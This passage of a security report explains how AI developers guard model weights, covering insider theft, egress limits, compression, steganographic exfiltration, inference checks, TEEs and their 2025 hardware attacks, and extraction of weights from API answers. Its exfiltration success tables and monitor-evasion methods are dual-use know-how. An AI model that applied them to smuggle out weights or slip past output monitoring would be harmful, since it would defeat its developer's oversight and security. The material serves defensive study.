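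**Two-person approval** requires a second employee to agree before the first can carry out a sensitive action. This suits rare events such as copying a weight file, but it would be impractical every time an engineer opens a design document. Google could have required approval for sending files to a personal account. Ding would then have had to explain to a colleague why he was making 129 uploads in one day. But the approver must be willing to refuse, and Ding's intern scanned Ding's badge for him without knowing what Ding was doing in China.

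**Data-loss monitoring** was already in place but failed because it relied on labels that Ding's method removed. A system that scans file contents might have detected the text of internal documents, though the thousands of screenshots would have been harder. ISL3 also calls for software that learns each employee's usual behaviour and flags departures from it. Nearly 600 uploads to a personal account in three months should be flagged as unusual for almost any employee, whatever the files are called.

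**Managed devices** are computers that the employer configures and controls. Google could lock Ding's laptop remotely and reconstruct his activity from its logs, but he could still use the laptop to upload material to a personal account. Blocking such uploads would have closed the route he used without hindering his work much. The limits on copying and screenshots at ISL3 would have stopped him before the upload. He could still have photographed his screen with a phone, but that would have been slower and, in an open office, riskier.

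**Vetting** would probably have done the least to prevent Ding's theft. When Google hired him in 2019, he had a good record at two American chip companies and, as far as the trial evidence shows, no plan to steal anything. He began talking to a recruiter in China in 2020 and took his first documents in 2022. Repeated checks might have uncovered his second job, but he hid it and told the investigator that he had no other work.

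Blocking uploads to personal accounts therefore looks like the best value of these measures. Ding would still have learned the same things, but he could have taken only what he could remember or photograph.

### When an employee leaves

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding on WeChat whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Most engineers who change employers rely on some version of this distinction, and the law broadly supports it by protecting trade secrets while letting people keep using their general skills and knowledge. But the distinction offers AI developers little reassurance when a secret is short enough for a departing employee to remember.

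Former employees are one of the six new routes in the RAND study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some may not realise that what they know belongs to their old employer. They recommend non-disclosure agreements, screening on departure and a clear explanation of what may not be shared. All these measures depend on honesty or the threat of a lawsuit, so they work best against carelessness.

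A company can do more about the copies a person takes. When Google questioned Ding on 8 December 2023, it accepted his word that he had deleted everything. If it had searched his past uploads then, it would have found the thousand earlier files three weeks sooner. By the Justice Department's account, that would have been before he downloaded the secrets to his own computer. Searching the previous year or two of uploads takes little work when the logs already exist, and a company could do it routinely for anyone who resigns from a sensitive post or moves company files to a personal account.

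Google cut off Ding's network access the night before it locked his laptop. In between, he deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop and emptied its trash folder. Much of the evidence might have been lost if the central logs had not survived.

### Research speed, trust and fairness

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to cause little disruption, ISL3 to impose constraints that staff begin to notice, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole organisation works. Their experts mostly agreed that strong measures were expensive but necessary against the best attackers. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

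Whether compartments are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce the expected loss from theft and how much they slow research. Suppose a theft would give a rival a year's worth of progress, and compartments would cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 20% to 10%. They would then save the company an average of 1.2 months of its lead per year. If they slowed its research by more than 10%, it would lose more than it saved. Both probabilities are invented, and this rough calculation leaves out the public harm if a dangerous technique spreads. Still, it suggests why a company might reasonably block personal uploads for everyone but reserve compartments for a few projects.

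Monitoring also reduces trust. A company can use the same logs to identify a thief or an employee who has been contacting a regulator, a journalist or another employer. ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers, which matters more as surveillance increases. By ISL4, the company asks employees to report personal relationships and reviews their publications. Researchers who can easily find another job may leave.

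Travel rules and reports on foreign contacts burden someone with parents in Shanghai far more than someone whose family lives in Ohio. US security clearances generally require citizenship, so a developer that relied on them at ISL5, rather than on the equivalent checks the RAND report also allows, would shut out many of the field's researchers.

Employees of Chinese origin have particular reason to worry about unfair suspicion. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage begun under the first Trump administration, brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin before the Biden administration ended it in 2022. At a hearing in Ding's case in April 2025, Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.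 Prosecutors told the jury that starting a business in China was no crime, and in June 2026 the judge rejected a defence claim that they had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, as Law360 reported. Ding did steal secrets, but employers that respond by watching Chinese-born staff more closely will put many innocent people under suspicion.

Screening staff by nationality would also miss American spies such as Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two officials cited in the RAND study. Montes was moved by ideology and Hanssen by money. The signs that should have alerted Google to Ding were all in his behaviour. He sent hundreds of work files to a personal account, and his badge and laptop were on different continents. A company can apply rules about such behaviour to all its staff, whatever their nationality.

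## How hard is it to move stolen weights out of a data centre?

An intruder who has reached the server that holds a model's weights still has to get the file out. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that the file can leave physically, for instance on a hard drive, or through the data centre's internet connection. Unlike a stolen password, which can be sent almost instantly, a terabyte of weights may take long enough to transfer over that connection for somebody to notice and cut the intruder off.

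The time it takes follows from a short formula:

transfer time = file size ÷ (compression factor × usable bandwidth)

The compression factor is the file's original size divided by its size after the thief compresses it. Usable bandwidth is the connection speed available to the thief, which may be far below the full speed. Engineers usually measure connection speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file contains eight trillion bits.

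| Usable bandwidth | One terabyte, uncompressed | After eightfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days |

At the highest speed, the theft is over before anyone can react, but at the lowest, the security team has days or months to find the intruder. Defenders therefore want to limit the usable bandwidth, and thieves want to compress the weights as much as possible.

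### Egress limits

Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed capping the total amount of data that inference servers can send out. The cap, or egress limit, sits at the boundary of the protected network, on equipment that an intruder inside does not control, so it holds even if the intruder has taken over every server. It has to cover all servers together, because 10,000 machines each sending one megabit per second would move a terabyte in 13 minutes.

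A developer can't limit uploads from a data centre to less than its customers need, because the answers they receive leave by the same route as stolen weights would. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post by a researcher working on such limits, guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. That averages 93 megabits per second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in a day. A commenter on the post put both a large data centre's daily output and a leading model's weights at between one and ten terabytes. A reply in the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* acknowledges that the method depends on the two being similar in size.

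In the worst case, the theft would take one day. Another commenter on the 2026 post objected that a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and that somebody would surely notice a day without service. A thief trying to avoid notice could use only the spare capacity that the operator keeps for busy periods. If that were a fifth of a terabyte a day, the theft would take five days.

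The developer can also reduce the outbound traffic it must allow by compressing answers before they leave the data centre. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict the text, so that only the parts it predicted poorly took up much space. With versions of the small model adapted to different subjects, they compressed chat answers to about 9% of their original size without losing any text. At that rate, a terabyte of daily traffic would shrink to 90 gigabytes, and a theft that took one day would take 11 instead. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers more concisely reduced the compressed size to about 3% of the original on maths and coding problems.

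The post's most extreme method sends just ten bits. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, then improves it by asking the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions. This fixed between 23% and 72% of the small model's mistakes on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that a larger model could solve. But much of the gain came from the extra thinking. On a set of school maths problems, the small model fixed 23% of its mistakes with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. According to the post, the method isn't ready for customers.

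Anthropic has said more than any other developer about using egress limits. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described "preliminary" bandwidth controls around the computing environments that hold its weights, and called them more experimental than its other measures. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken deep into its systems would still struggle to remove the weights before somebody noticed. Setting up the controls had already made it work out how data left its network. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

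The report gave no figure for the limit, and outsiders still can't judge how tight it is. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic now lists egress limits among ten controls on its weights, but has redacted caveats on six of them without showing which six. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes easier ways to access its models' abilities.

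### How small a thief could make the file

Engineers compress models to make them cheaper to run, and the compressed version has to work straight away, but a thief can accept a file that needs days of repair. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how much further this lets a thief compress the weights.

They imagine an intruder who controls an inference server but cannot walk out with a drive. The operator inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. Hiding data in innocent material is called steganography. Their model of success breaks the usable bandwidth into three parts:

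days needed = model size ÷ (compression factor × output per account per day × number of accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data)

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, 200,000 fake accounts, a tenth of the output available for hidden data, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With those inputs and 32-fold compression, the formulas give these results:

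| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed | Chance of success | Compressed 32-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | Over 99% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99% | 4.5 hours | Over 99% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99% | 7 minutes | Over 99% |

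The estimated chances of success are less reliable than the estimated times. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a more active intruder might be easier to detect, but their model doesn't account for this. If the daily chance of detection were 1% instead of 0.1%, the chance of success in the compressed text-only case would fall from 83% to 15%. The type of output matters at least as much as compression. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out images, speech and video, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

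To test the compression, they replaced groups of weights with approximations, then trained the model further to repair the damage. They measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
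| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

After 14-fold compression (the paper calls it 16-fold) and repair, the smaller model's test score was 1.6 points lower than the original's. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. The test score doesn't reflect all the damage, though. On ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did.

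The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it had received only a twentieth as much repair training, and more might have reduced the loss. The paper's claim that thieves could reach 100-fold compression rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights stayed close to their original values at 160-fold. The researchers did not fully test what that model could still do. Eightfold compression therefore looks realistic if the thief starts from two bytes per parameter. If the developer already serves the model at one byte per parameter, the equivalent figure is fourfold.

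### Weights that resist compression or keep changing

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. The first was extra training that made rows of weights less alike, and so harder to compress. It made compression only 3% to 10% less effective, which would lengthen a 12-day theft to about 13 days.

The second defence uses the fact that many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers. For example, if a program doubles the numbers in one part of a calculation and halves them in the next, the result doesn't change. A server could switch between equivalent versions every few minutes, so that a piece copied in the morning would not fit one copied in the afternoon. But some combinations of the weights stay the same in every version, and a thief can use them to convert the pieces to a common form. In the experiments, this took little computation for a single layer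 (one of the stages a model's calculation passes through), but recovering every layer at once was much harder. The defence might slow a thief down, but the paper concludes that it is not enough alone.

The third, an identifying mark, is for use after a theft.

### Checking the answers for hidden weights

A defender can also look for data hidden in a model's answers. Karvonen's 2024 filter flags answers to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a careful thief can hide data in text that reads naturally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed a stricter check that recalculates the answer (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025).

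A model usually picks each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice. The check works as follows:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate server, with a trusted copy of the model, repeats the calculation for a random sample of answers.
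3. It flags tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce.

Untampered runs of a model on the same prompt and seed do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. When researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 95% of the points in the text had only one continuation. An intruder can still hide data at the other points by choosing between plausible tokens, with a choice between two conveying one bit.

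The team tested the check on four open-weight models with 500 prompts from real chats. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, an intruder who avoided flagged tokens could send less than 0.5% of the information that the same text could carry without the check. A theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. The team calculated this limit for any method of hiding data in those answers, so a real thief would probably send less. But the prompts were ordinary, and the team accepts that an attacker might find others that let more data through.

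The false-alarm rate is 0.01% of honest tokens in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives a figure that could mean 1%. Even at the lower rate, about one in 20 500-token answers would contain a flagged token. The operator therefore has to look for patterns across many answers, and the paper leaves open how best to do so.

The computing cost of checking answers is modest. A server can check a finished answer in one pass, which by one estimate is three to five times as efficient as writing it, so checking 1% of the traffic would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The greater expense may be a second server that an intruder on the first cannot reach. The complete log of prompts and answers is also a new store of confidential data, and some customers pay for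 a service that keeps no such log.

The guarantee holds only if nobody has tampered with the checking server or the log. The intruder must be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check, and must have no side channel, such as the timing of answers. Every outgoing message must also answer an incoming one. The check covers only text, and it detects a theft without preventing it unless the operator holds answers back until they pass.

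If the assumptions hold, the check would cut the amount a thief can hide in each word from the about five bits that Brown and colleagues allow to roughly a tenth of a bit. Their 188-day theft through text would then take more than 20 years.

It would also be expensive. A commenter on *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* estimated that, at $25 per million tokens, a thief would pay $1.4 million for enough answers to carry a terabyte. The commenter counted a terabyte as one trillion bits instead of eight trillion, so the correct figure is about $11 million. With the check in place, the cost would exceed $2 billion. Compression would reduce the cost, and a thief using stolen accounts would leave somebody else to pay it.

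### When file size offers no protection

An egress limit protects only the copies behind it. Anthropic's 2025 report lists stolen employee devices and office break-ins among the ways attackers might reach its weights. If a researcher keeps a copy on a laptop, someone who steals the laptop can send the weights over any home connection. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless only while the thief lacks the key. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe an intruder who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded server and then needs only the key from the well-guarded one. A key may be only 32 bytes long, so no practical egress limit would keep it from leaving.

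Small models are also easy to move. Many companies adapt an open-weight model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves, so only the adapter is secret. The 2026 post on text compression gives a typical adapter size of 10 to 200 megabytes. If a company's normal traffic were one gigabyte a day, a thief sending data at that rate could move a 100-megabyte adapter out in 2.4 hours, or in 13 minutes at one megabit per second. Egress limits therefore protect the customers of a company like Fireworks, which stores such adapters, much less than they protect the developer of a terabyte-sized model.

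Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is reasonable if the thief wants to run the model, but even a fragment can show how the developer arranged the layers. If the security team cuts a thief off at 60%, the thief may also come back for the rest, as long as the developer is still using the same weights.

### What a mark in the weights can prove

The third defence in the Brown paper hides a message in the weights by changing selected numbers very slightly. The message records the time and the server's location, and only someone who knows which numbers to read can recover it. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the message's bits had changed, and an error-correcting code restored the full message.

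That was a mild test, since the repair training in the same paper's compression experiment used about 800 times as many tokens. The researchers did not test the mark against someone trying to remove it, and they report no test on a compressed copy.

If the mark survives and the owner obtains the suspect file, the mark can show which copy the file came from, and when and where that copy was in use. This helps investigators decide which logs to search and gives the owner evidence for a lawsuit. It doesn't identify the thief, since many employees and any intruder may have had access to the same server. The owner also can't read the mark if the thief keeps the weights private and sells only the model's answers.

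A court might also ask whether the owner chose the positions after seeing the file, because someone who can choose them freely can find a "mark" in almost any set of numbers. The owner can answer this by depositing the secret key with an independent party before any theft.

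## Can weights and data stay protected while a model is running?

Encryption, which makes a file unreadable without its key, can protect weights stored on a drive or backup and weights crossing a network. But ordinary encryption does not protect data while it is being used, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

Weights are hard to protect while a model is running because the processor has to do arithmetic on them. Suppose one weight is 7 and the model needs to multiply it by 5. If encryption has turned the 7 into 88,213, the result is 441,065, which does not decrypt to 35. The server therefore decrypts the weights first. Because it needs them for every token, it keeps them decrypted in memory for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system can copy them from memory, and on a rented machine that may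 include the cloud company's staff.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing tries to close this gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Large models run on GPUs, and Nvidia introduced a confidential mode for these with its Hopper chips, according to Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. It works only alongside a TEE on the server's main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a server that combines TDX with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. An owner could start a model on such a server like this:

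1. The cloud company starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) inside the TEE. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. It also records a fingerprint of the software it loads, which would change if anyone altered a single character.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and sets up an encrypted link to the processor.
3. Both chips sign attestation reports, which state what they are running. Anyone can check the signatures against the chipmakers' published certificates.
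4. A key server, which the owner of the weights runs elsewhere, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. It also checks that the reports are new, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key to the weights in a form that only this TEE can open.
6. Software inside the TEE decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.
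7. A user's question arrives encrypted. The TEE decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

The owner now has to guard the key server at least as well as the weight file. The owner can keep the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. It can also give each copy of the weights a different key, so one stolen key opens only one copy. Changing a key later protects new copies, but a thief who has an old backup and its key can still open it.

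The list of approved software needs as much protection as the key. An engineer who can add a program to the list could use it to write the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk without stealing the key. Changes should be rare enough that the owner can require two people to approve each one.

### Whom the owner still has to trust

Schneier describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. The owner of the weights no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or software. It still has to trust Intel and Nvidia to design their chips properly and keep their signing keys secret, and it has to trust anyone who can open the server's case. It also has to trust its own program inside the TEE, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program has a security hole.

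Published descriptions disagree about whether the GPU keeps weights encrypted in its memory. Asad and Grunseid say it does, but they measured speed and did not audit security. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), citing the study by Gu and colleagues, write in *CloakLM* that the GPU controls which programs may read its memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. This second account is more plausible, because the GPU reads the weights for every token and decrypting them each time would slow it down badly. If it is right, someone who got past the access controls or probed the memory chips directly could read the weights.

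The protected area is also limited in size. Jain and colleagues report that the largest one Nvidia offers covers a single rack of its Vera Rubin machines. Confidential mode does not encrypt traffic between racks, so a developer that spreads a model over several racks must protect those connections separately. The protection also fails if even one of the machines lacks a TEE.

### What the protection costs

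Measured slowdowns from confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced the number of tokens Nvidia's H100 produces per second by 4% to 8%. The loss shrank as the GPU handled longer inputs and more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on an H100 in Google's cloud, where users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

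| Study | Chip and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100, answering requests | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, model with 7 billion parameters | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, model with 30 billion parameters | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, adapted software | About 1.5% or 3% |
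| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, traced most of the difference to software. The GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, but each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer to reach it. The extra time per step, in which the model adds one token to each answer it is writing, is therefore:

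added time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step. The formula gives an added delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured 2.28. A step normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In a simplified test program, it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Confidential mode also slows standard software by making the GPU wait while the processor collects each new token. A software patch lets the GPU keep working during that step. The patch does not help with the encryption of traffic between GPUs, which slows those connections by 10% to 18%. Training involves a lot of this traffic, so it remains slower.

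A company needs about 18% more GPUs to serve the same customers if it loses 15% of its throughput, but about 3% more if it loses 3%. That difference could determine whether a developer that spends billions on computing uses confidential mode. The best results come from a company with a stake in the technology, though Asad and Grunseid write that Nvidia has reported similar ones. Wang and colleagues turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with, so their figures may not match those of a fully secured server.

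### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025 researchers published three attacks on TEEs. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory, and exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the result each time, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas Intel wanted to protect a terabyte on servers.

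The Battering RAM attack requires a device that costs less than 50 euros and brief access to a server's motherboard. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, lists data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of such access. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack can read and change protected memory on Intel machines and plant a back door in a protected virtual machine on AMD machines.

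WireTap also needs physical access and uses second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers obtained an Intel server's attestation key, the secret it uses to sign its reports, within 45 minutes.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to the DDR5 memory in current servers (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*). Its equipment also costs less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. However, the attacker must also control the server's operating system. Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

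The loss of attestation keys is the most serious result for anyone protecting weights. An attacker who has one can sign a report for a TEE that does not exist. Chuang and colleagues ran AI programs with no protection and still passed Nvidia's check, using an attestation from a different computer. A key server that relied on these reports would send the attacker the key to the weights. The attacker would not need to touch the server that normally runs the model, because a forged report can come from a machine the attacker owns.

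Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to the company's earlier position. In its reply to the first two attacks, Intel (2025) noted that it had described the limits of this encryption in 2021. It also pointed to a mode on newer chips that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

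Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what TEEs are supposed to guard against. How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker. For a developer renting servers in a well-guarded data centre, a TEE still makes theft harder for remote intruders and for administrators who have only software access. Such attackers are probably more common than those who can tamper with the hardware. But a TEE offers little assurance against a state that can recruit a technician or order a cloud company to cooperate.

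A software update can't repair the weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors, and according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic at present. An owner can instead have its key server accept only particular processors it knows are in guarded buildings. A key from the attacker's own machine would then be useless, but the owner would again have to trust the data centre's staff. Some attacks also don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips using only software.

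### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

If the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory, the owner can at least make a copy of that memory hard to interpret. Serving software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks, more or less in the order the model uses them. A thief who copies the raw memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and ends. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to break this pattern in three ways:

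- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights around the memory in pages of two megabytes, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.
- It fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The GPU keeps a map of where everything is, so the model's answers don't change. In tests, the share of the weights' address ranges that occupied continuous memory fell from over 90% to under 3%. The team rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Reshuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the model ran at normal speed in between. The meaningless traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. It also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, so theft would still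 be very fast.

Scattering the pages gives more protection, because 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which a thief could arrange in about 3 × 10³⁵ orders. But this number overstates the difficulty for a thief who can test whether two pages belong together without arranging the rest. If the model is adapted from an open-weight model, the thief could probably match each page to the published version. Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who tried whole arrangements until one gave the right answer, and they tested traffic interception only in a simulation with a small image classifier.

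CloakLM also assumes that nobody has taken over the server's operating system, because an intruder there could read the map. It suits an owner that controls its own server software but worries about other machines connected to the same hardware. The team describes its aim as making theft harder, and presents CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing.

### Splitting a model on a customer's device

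Some developers install models on customers' phones, cameras or computers, where a customer may try to steal the weights. These devices often have a trusted execution environment (TEE) that is too small and slow to run a whole model, alongside an ordinary GPU that the customer can inspect. In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) divide the work so that the GPU does most of the arithmetic on disguised weights and the TEE corrects the results.

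The method splits each weight into parts:

true weight = visible remainder + secret coefficient × visible random number

Suppose the true weight is 7, which the developer splits into 1 + 2 × 3. The GPU receives the 1 and the 3, shuffled among decoys. The TEE keeps the 2 and a record of the order. For an input of 5, the GPU returns 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 5 = 15, and the TEE calculates 5 + 2 × 15 = 35, which equals 7 × 5. The real method does this with whole blocks of weights and several random blocks. The TEE also adds random numbers to the input and later subtracts their effect, so the GPU never receives the customer's unmasked data.

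On one image classifier, the protected version ran at 69% to 73.5% of the speed of the same TEE and GPU without the disguise. GroupCover, an earlier method, ran at about 56%. The protection did not reduce accuracy in any of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Zheng and colleagues tested the secrecy by comparing copies made using the visible weights with copies trained only on the model's answers to questions. With unprotected weights, the first kind were 2.6 times as accurate as the second. The ratio fell to 1.14 with GroupCover and 0.56 with the new method. A ratio below one means that using the disguised weights made the copies less accurate, so a thief would do better to ignore them and rely on the model's answers. At best, therefore, the method makes a model on a customer's device about as hard to copy as one behind an API.

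The researchers assume that the TEE is perfectly secure, which is optimistic when the thief has the device. They tested only small image classifiers and leave attention, a central operation in language models, for future work.

### Computing without decrypting

Two cryptographic methods avoid the need for a trusted chip. Homomorphic encryption scrambles numbers in such a way that a server can still calculate with them. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,001, and the user encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key:

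3 → 3 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,008

4 → 4 + 2 × 1,001 = 2,006

A server that has only the two results can add them to get 7,014, or multiply them to get 10,046,048. The user divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 7 for the sum and 12 for the product. An attacker could easily work out the key to this toy system, so real systems add small random errors to every number. The errors grow with each calculation, and the server needs a great deal of computing to shrink them before they corrupt the answer.

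The user usually holds the key and the server holds the weights unencrypted, so the server can't read the user's question but can read the weights. To hide the weights from a cloud company, the developer would have to encrypt them too, and somebody with the key would have to decrypt every answer.

Secure multiparty computation splits each secret number among several servers. A weight of 7 could become 20 on one server and −13 on another. To multiply it by 5, the servers calculate 100 and −65, which add up to 35, and neither server learns the weight. When the input is secret too, the servers must exchange messages for each round of multiplications, so network delays slow the computation. Secrecy depends on the servers' operators not combining their parts of the secret numbers.

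Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation are both far slower than a TEE. In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2024) used homomorphic encryption to run BERT-base, a model with only 110 million parameters, and needed about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) used multiparty computation across three servers to run a language model with seven billion parameters, which took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours.

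Wang and colleagues tested a model of the same size on a single H100. Without confidential mode, it gave each user about 28 tokens per second, roughly 8,500 times as fast. The hardware differed, and cryptographers have improved their methods since. But even a hundredfold improvement would leave cryptographic methods about 85 times slower, while a well-configured TEE slows a model by 18% or less. Cryptographic methods are therefore more practical for small models and very sensitive questions, such as a hospital's query about a patient, than for serving a leading model to the public.

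### Hiding users' data from the developer

A TEE that hides a developer's weights from a cloud company can also hide a user's questions from the developer. Apple uses a related design in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software its servers run and records the fingerprint of each version in a public log. Before sending a request, the phone checks that a server is running one of the listed versions, then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Apple designed the software to delete the user's data after answering and to prevent its own administrators from seeing it.

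Users still have to trust Apple's chips, because Apple both designs the hardware and runs the servers. But outside researchers can inspect the software for code that keeps data, a check Notion did not have on Fireworks.

This kind of privacy makes misuse harder to detect. If a developer can't read conversations, its staff can't investigate a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack, and any safety filter has to run inside the TEE. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues' check for hidden weights also requires a complete log of questions and answers, which the developer can't keep unless the log stays inside a TEE.

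## Can a model's weights be calculated from its answers?

Encryption and guarded hardware can stop people from copying the weight file, but customers still receive answers that the model calculates from those weights. If the model is simple enough, a customer can calculate every weight from the answers. Researchers have recovered only a close approximation of the last layer from commercial language models, along with some facts about the models' size and design.

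### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested online services that trained small models on a customer's data and then answered questions with them. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

total = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + b

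probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose a bank uses two inputs to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. An attacker who receives the probability can reverse the second formula to get the total. Three questions then reveal both weights and the constant:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 26.9% | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
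| (0, 1) | 1.8% | −4 | w₂ = −3 |

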